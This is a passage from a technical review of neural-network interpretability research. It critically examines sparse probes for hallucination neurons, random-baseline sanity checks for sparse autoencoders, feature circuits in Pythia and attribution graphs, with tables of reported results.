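$$r_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

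the size of what the neuron writes into its layer's output relative to the size of the whole output. They then trained an L1-penalised probe on these values and kept the neurons with positive weights.

Across six models with up to 70 billion parameters, probes that read fewer than one in 1,000 neurons detected hallucinated trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The sparse probes also mostly worked on other kinds of questions, but on questions about invented entities, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, below the 51% from random neurons.

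Gao and colleagues also multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant, so they more often accepted false premises, gave up correct answers when challenged and followed harmful instructions. This is evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, but the experiment did not include a control that scaled random neurons. The effect was also on compliance rather than directly on the trivia errors the probe had learned to detect.

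Two studies tested factual errors directly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained similar probes on five models and six subject areas, then zeroed the selected neurons in three of the models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) zeroed seven to nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B.

| Study and model | Measure | Before | Probe-selected neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
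|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi, three models | Hallucination rate | – | +0.19 points | about 0 |
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma | Accuracy, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma | Accuracy, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The change in the first row could easily be due to chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons' activity indicates hallucination but can't be used to control it. Their probes also transferred badly between subjects. The chance of ranking a wrong answer above a right one was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects, where guessing would give 0.5. Some of their "hallucinations" are just wrong answers on tasks such as classifying financial sentiment, so the mixture of tasks may explain part of the poor transfer.

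Cavus and colleagues interpret their result as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. The drops in accuracy are statistically significant, but the test compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the random control. If these neurons caused hallucinations, zeroing them should have made the model more accurate, but it made the model less accurate. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, which looks more like general damage. Their set may include neurons with negative weights, which signal correct answers, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the original claim.

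Cavus and colleagues' check on the selection itself is more useful, because it finds the two-neuron problem in a real model. Of 22 selected neurons in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. Neurons correlated at 0.7 share only about half their variance, so they are far from perfect copies. When the selection was repeated on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. When the L1 penalty was replaced with L2, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed among the top-ranked ones. Cavus and colleagues haven't yet ablated the correlated neurons, so nobody knows whether the probe picked the neurons the model uses or others correlated with them.

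### Selecting by probe or by gradient

The quantity $r_j$ contains no gradient, so it measures how much a neuron writes but not whether later layers respond. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared scoring rules in causal tests and found that every rule with a gradient did much better than three activation-based rules without one. One of those three was activation times the size of the neuron's output weights, which is $r_j$ without the division. A probe adds labels to this score, so the comparison doesn't settle how well probes select neurons.

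*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) is closer to a direct test. It traces which internal features of Llama-3.2-1B influence a probe's score and which influence the model's next word. Ablating features that influenced only the probe changed the top prediction in 0% of cases, while ablating those that influenced only the prediction changed it in 100%. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the study had sorted the features by their estimated influence on the output, and the second group was usually larger. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can rely on parts of the network that the prediction doesn't need. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines the same separation with SAE features, which *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also uses as inputs to probes.

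Gradients can help find small sets of neurons that a model's behaviour depends on. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They scored each neuron by the change in its activation between a singular and a plural version of the sentence, multiplied by a gradient computed with the network's non-linear steps held fixed. About 200 neurons were enough to recover nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other neurons were set to their average activations, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. The probe studies of hallucination report no comparable result, though hallucination is also a much less well-defined behaviour.

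### Probes as a source of candidates

Probes have an advantage over gradients here because they need only labelled examples, while a gradient needs an output to differentiate. That output is obvious for verb agreement, but "this text is in French" slightly affects thousands of predictions and has no single output. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) points out that attribution methods find neurons that matter to a prediction but don't show what concept those neurons have learned.

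Gurnee and colleagues defend sparse probes as a quick way to find neurons for closer study, but warn that probing gives little insight into causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, likewise treats probing as a proper way to generate hypotheses for causal tests, but not as proper grounds for claiming that a model uses a property. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288 neurons. Ablating each one separately on a large body of text would take a great deal of computation, while ablating a shortlist of 20 is easy.

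A shortlist can still leave out the neuron that matters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest repeatedly removing the selected neurons and probing again to find the redundant ones. In the two-neuron example, this would put both A and B on the list, and ablating them separately and together would show how the network uses them. Cavus and colleagues offer neuron 4146 in layer 16 as a candidate for such tests. Their probes selected it on two datasets in Gemma and again in MedGemma, but the researchers have not yet ablated it on its own.

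## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Neurons and concepts often don't match one to one, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for concepts as directions in a layer's activation space instead of as single neurons. This relies on the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is trained to learn these directions from data and to write each activation as a sum of a few of them.

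SAE features often score well on tests of interpretability and usefulness. Since 2025, several groups have compared these scores with those of SAEs that are partly random or were trained on a random network, and these baselines often score almost as well.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of an SAE reads a layer's activations $x$ on one token (a word or part of a word) and computes an activation $z_j$ for each feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its activation and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat x$:

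$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. In the original design it is a ReLU, and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the L1 norm of the feature activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

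The L1 penalty also weakens the features that stay active. If a single feature with a true strength of 3 accounts for $x$, and the autoencoder gives it strength $z$, the loss is $(3-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 3 - \lambda/2$. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this effect in a small artificial model by keeping the same active features and re-optimising only their strengths. The average strength rose by 22.5%.

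TopK SAEs avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations on each token. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit on average over a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct $x$ by itself, which encourages that part to hold the more general concepts.

A typical SAE dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 activations, with perhaps 160 active on a given token. The loss compares $x$ only with $\hat x$ and doesn't measure how later layers use $x$, so a low loss doesn't establish that the network treats any $d_j$ as a separate quantity.

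### Naming the features

Nobody can label 73,728 features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. A typical procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the passages on which the feature is most active, for instance the top 15.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common, such as "expressions of future deadlines".
3. Give a second language model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick out the ones that do.

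The interpretability score is the second model's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the second model receives passages with some words marked and predicts whether those words activated the feature.

A high score means a short description predicts when the feature is active. This kind of legibility is useful and, unlike a person's impression of a heat map, testable. But the procedure never changes the feature's activation or measures the network's output, so it can't establish what the feature does.

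### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In one copy, they redrew every weight matrix at random with the same mean and variance as the trained one. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised everything else. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained network but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

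One hundred features from each SAE were named and scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models.

The control helps explain the result. In a random network with fixed embeddings, the word "nature" enters as the same vector every time, so the activations can still reveal which word it was. An SAE can therefore learn a direction for "nature", and the description "active on the word nature" is correct and predicts very well when that direction is active. In the control, the embedding changes at every occurrence, so no such direction exists.

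Heap and colleagues tested for these simple features by measuring how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature for one word has $H = 0$, and one spread evenly over eight words has $H = 3$. In trained networks this entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features stayed close to single words.

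Commenters in a forum thread about the result gave the same explanation. One quoted a 2023 control experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-word features but couldn't make much sense of the others.

The comparison resembles the randomisation test for attribution maps. Guided backpropagation fails that test because its maps hardly change when the later weights do. With SAEs, the features do change and only their average score stays similar, so the problem is with the score. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. They also cite work on chess models, where researchers could compare features with the state of the board. In that work, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

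### Recovering known features

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each sample by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the way the data was made.

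In the more realistic version, some directions occurred thousands of times more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most frequent directions.

An SAE can explain much of the variance by learning only the most common directions. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. Ignoring a direction that occurs once in 100,000 samples barely reduces the variance explained.

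Rarity only partly explains the poor recovery. When every direction was equally frequent, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 directions. The task was solvable, since TopK found 99.9% of them.

Many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the data. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, so subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times would remove roughly 90%, even if none of the directions is a true feature. An ordinary encoder can't search step by step like this, but Matching Pursuit SAEs do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found in *SynthSAEBench* that this design improves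 reconstruction without learning the true features.

SynthSAEBench is a larger artificial benchmark with 16,384 features, some of them correlated and some arranged in hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog". In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, Matryoshka performed best despite its poor reconstruction, though no design was perfect. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark with 20 active features, Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one, at 0.31, and TopK had the highest, at 0.64. The two studies used different measures and apparently different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK in their main comparison. The finding that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good feature recovery is well supported, but which design recovers features best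 isn't settled.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines that couldn't fully learn:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts the encoder, so it can still choose when each direction is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random, and training may turn each one only as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above, which allows about 37 degrees. The encoder trains freely.
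- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and never change, which largely fixes when each feature is active. Training adjusts the activation threshold and the decoder.

Besides measuring interpretability, they ran two tests from *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of SAE evaluations. Sparse probing trains a classifier on one or a few SAE features, as earlier researchers had done with neurons. Causal editing, based on a benchmark called RAVEL, swaps selected feature activations between two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks the model's answers. After a good edit, the model answers that Paris is in Japan but still answers that its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

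In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table gives detailed results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
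|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, whose probing score with five features is almost 13 points below the trained SAE's. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the baselines are equally good. It is fair to say that the baselines "nearly match" the trained SAEs if the best baseline is chosen for each test, but no single baseline comes that close across the tests.

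### Which part each test measures

The interpretability score uses only the encoder, because it depends on when a feature is active and not on its decoder direction. The same is true of sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) confirmed this on a published SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B by shuffling the decoder's directions among the features. Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, using a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

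| SAE | Interpretability | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Encoder and decoder random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling gives every feature the wrong direction, yet interpretability and probing don't change. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their high interpretability is not evidence that random features look meaningful. The frozen encoder is the proper test of that, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even so, with tens of thousands of random features, some concepts will match one by chance. In Chanin's test, the fully random SAE closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing and the published SAE's probing accuracy.

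Causal editing uses the decoder too, so the soft-frozen decoder's 0.728 deserves more attention. But its directions aren't simply random. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u ,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a perpendicular direction that training can choose. The learned part supplies 36% of the squared length, and its cosine similarity with a true feature could be as high as 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this layer. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a baseline has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature. That is correct, but a partial match may be enough for an edit. Their better evidence is that tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which cuts the learned part to about 10% of the squared length, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

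The editing score also has a high floor in some settings. An edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder baseline had collapsed. It explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Close editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about either dictionary.

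Chanin's results come closest to a reply, because a completely random SAE did worse than the published one on all six SAEBench tests examined. But a good score still doesn't guarantee a good SAE, and Chanin found other faults in the tests. One test measures how well ablating SAE features removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained ones. Among four variants of the Matryoshka design, the top scorer on many tests changed with the random seed of the training run.

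More training data also makes little difference to the scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the data from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the scores of SAEs for a small Pythia model only from 0.659 to 0.683 on interpretability and from 0.719 to 0.735 on one-feature probing. Chanin also cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. If different dictionaries score equally well, the score can't be a reason to believe that a particular one lists the network's own concepts.

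A high score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE is faithful. The features of trained SAEs may still be meaningful, because a trained SAE could be much better than a baseline in ways the tests don't measure. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point, describing their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs. They ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on every test. Nobody appears to have published a design that clearly beats all three baselines on every test. TopK did best on their artificial data, but on real activations its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained one.

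Some researchers have started to compare their own SAE findings with random baselines. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the traces that further training leaves in a model. A random encoder of the same width and sparsity detected them too, so the paper doesn't attribute the result to SAE features.

### SAE features as inputs to probes

If SAE features correspond to a model's concepts, they should make it easier to train a probe when data are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes use the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The baselines are five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

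The researchers measured what a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. Choosing on validation data prevents a method from looking good merely because someone picked its best test result.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result of using SAE probes |
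|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Often worse than logistic regression |

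For label noise and shifted data, validation results would be misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

The failure on shifted data shows that a feature's description can suggest a more general concept than the feature represents. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a 0.99 chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. On French translations this chance fell to 0.64, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

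In one encouraging case, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text did better than logistic regression on sentences that a standard grammar dataset had apparently mislabelled. But logistic regression could also identify the suspicious labels. Similarly, SAE probes that combined information from all the tokens in a text beat the baselines on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baselines a good way of combining tokens too.

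These results show how useful SAEs are for probing, which is only indirect evidence about their faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Still, better probing was one of the more concrete benefits claimed for SAEs, and it mostly disappeared against strong baselines.

### Matching a direction without ever being active

Artificial models allow a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the true features and can intervene on the SAE. Bal's July 2026 audit used a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. It represented 22 of the features and dropped the other 10. Bal trained a good TopK SAE and a deliberately poor one on the network's activations, then matched each true feature to the closest SAE direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 as recovery. Bal then presented each feature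 alone, set the matching SAE feature to zero and measured the change in the output.

| SAE | True features recovered | Recovered, but ablation has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 |

In each of the five cases, the ablation did nothing because the SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present, even though the similarity between the two ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998.

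Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure for inactive features, up to 77% of those recovered in the poor SAE. This comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of 22 matched features were inactive. But that SAE had recovered only about 11% of the features at the 0.9 cut-off, so most of the 17 did not count as recovered. The figures of 2 in 22 and 3 in 18 are the better summary.

This happens because the toy network stores some pairs of features along one line, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learns a single direction for the line. Its encoder outputs only positive activations, so the SAE feature activates for one member of the pair and not the other. Bal's similarity measure ignores the sign, so a cosine of −0.9998 counts as almost perfect recovery. A signed measure would have rejected all five matches. The finding therefore partly reflects a poor definition of recovery, although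 other studies, including *SynthSAEBench*, also ignore the sign.

The audit is small, with a single researcher, and its final counts come from one training run per SAE. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser cut-off of 0.5. One of the seven matching features was never active on its concept, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

Bal could still change the output by forcing the five silent features on with a negative sign. In the good SAE, this raised the output for the missing true feature 203 times as much as it moved the other outputs in one case, and 310 times as much in the other. A feature can therefore pass only one of the two tests, removing it or adding it.

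## Interventions on small sets of sparse autoencoder features

Researchers who intervene on small sets of SAE features in real models face three separate questions: whether changing the features can steer the output, whether the model relies on them when nobody intervenes, and whether the set leaves out other features that matter.

### Finding a circuit by gradient and testing it by ablation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features behind particular behaviours of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They trained SAEs on the outputs of its attention and feed-forward blocks and on its residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Each SAE splits an activation $x$ into features and a remainder:

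$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. The terms add up to $x$ exactly, so rewriting the model this way leaves its output unchanged. Each feature and error term at each token position becomes a node that an experimenter can overwrite.

To measure a node's effect, Marks and colleagues use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but $a$ takes its value from the second:

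$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Measuring this directly takes one run per node. Attribution patching instead estimates it for all nodes from a single backward pass:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $a_{\text{patch}}$ is zero, this is the node's contribution with the sign reversed. The estimate was accurate for most nodes but too small in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, as integrated gradients does. They kept nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. Using the absolute value helps with cancellation, because two features that add 5 and −5 both stay in the circuit.

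They then tested each circuit by setting all other nodes to their averages and computing the sufficiency score defined earlier, which they call faithfulness. Their completeness test computes the same score for everything outside the circuit. This score equals one minus the necessity score and should ideally be 0. The test is a weaker requirement than the completeness criterion from the GPT-2 name study.

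On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed performance on the task, but it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

The comparison favors the features in two ways. An error term counts as one node even though it is a whole vector, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with a neuron isn't fair. They also began the ablations at layer 2, because early nodes respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences. The result for neurons may also depend on how they were chosen. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to recover nearly all of a verb preference, using a different gradient rule and a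 much larger model.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand was also less faithful than their main result suggests. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to read. The resulting diagram shows features that detect the subject's number, features that detect the start of the intervening clause, and features that promote the matching verb. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so about four-fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes it leaves out.

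### When a reconstruction can stand in for the model

The reconstruction errors made up only 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, but when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model performed much worse. Removing the error terms from the attention and feed-forward blocks did less damage. A small error can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

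Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tried to determine when the error is small enough to ignore. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, leave the rest of the model alone, and use the patched model to bound the original model's average loss $R(M)$:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta .$$

$R(h)$ is the loss of the patched model when it is restricted to features seen in a calibration sample. The gap $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the fully reconstructed model. The last term covers inputs that need a feature outside the sample, where $\eta$ is the share of such inputs and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The bound also includes terms for sampling error, which shrink as the test data grow. The layer is certifiable if the bound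 is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Same top token as the original | Loss with reconstruction (original: 5.29 bits) | Bound with unlimited data | Certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.72 | 26.29 | No |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.13 | 19.32 | No |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.72 | 17.05 | No |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.73 | 12.52 | Yes |
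| 24 | 46.6% | 7.90 | 10.72 | Yes |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.21 | 7.17 | Yes |

Reconstructions in later layers were more accurate, and fewer layers remained to amplify their errors. In GPT-2 small, depth made much less difference.

A certificate is a weak guarantee. Layer 20 passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction nearly two times in three. The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary, since layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits and the term for missing features adds about 0.9 bits. The poor results in early layers may partly reflect the test, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 strongest features on each token whatever sparsity rule the SAE normally uses. Their certificate covers only prediction, and they say it doesn't establish what any feature does. Still, the table gives good reason to keep the error terms in a circuit, or at least to report the results without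 them.

### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people can use a feature circuit to correct a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. In a method they call SHIFT, they found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, read the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

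| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
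| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time, so the 55 features carried nearly all of the unwanted cue. Removing them removed the behaviour, which is strong evidence that the classifier relied on them. The result also goes beyond output fidelity, because the edit changed the classifier's answers in the particular way intended.

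The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the human labels were accurate. Marks and colleagues point out that human judgement matched a selection made with balanced labels. But both methods chose 55 features from the same 67, so the two selections must share at least 43. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would be a better comparison. The neuron result is also hard to interpret, because 55 neurons is a severe limit given that it took hundreds to destroy performance on verb agreement. Marks and colleagues gave up on having people select neurons because almost none were interpretable, so the features' legibility was a practical advantage here.

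### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, trace how one feature activates the next on a single prompt. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

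Here $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ approximates the feed-forward output at layer $\ell$. Replacing the real feed-forward blocks with these approximations gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were moderately difficult, and the original model answered them correctly with less than 80% confidence.

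Half is too low for explaining a given prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each one. It adds back the reconstruction errors and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. Its output then matches the original exactly, but only by construction, as in the pathway method of Khakzar and colleagues. Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear. If $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes from feature $s$ to feature $t$, then

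$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its activation threshold. The sum also includes the input tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph draws each $A_{s\to t}$ as an arrow.

The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the final diagram has separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output. Training, pruning and human grouping can each leave something out of the readable diagram.

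To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues perturb the features in the original model and measure the effect on later features and on the output. Across prompts, they found the results "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations, which is a verbal assessment rather than a rate of agreement. In one case, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both final digits were 9. The route that estimates the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph had correctly separated the final-digit route from the size route but couldn't predict the exact answer.

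These checks are better evidence that the features can steer the model than that the model normally relies on them. The experimenters usually reversed the sign of a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, which pushes the model into a state it wouldn't normally reach. For the acronym prompt, they also chose the range of layers where each intervention lowered the output most, which makes a large effect easier to find. They held attention patterns fixed during the perturbations, so the checks miss any effect that works by changing where the model attends. The word "National" had almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main role is to affect where the model attends.

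Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to an overview by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 6,600 SAE features and then built a related replacement model for images. A replacement model can still contain a mechanism that the original lacks, as Olah's transcoder for absolute values did, so perturbing the original model is still essential.

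### Removing one feature at different depths

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether models rely on the simplest kind of feature, one tied to a single word. They selected features whose direction closely matched one token's embedding, subtracted each feature wherever it was active, and recorded the change in that token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). As controls, they removed random features of similar strength. The table shows the number of layers where removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did, and how often the token roughly kept its rank, meaning that its rank number at most doubled.

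| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
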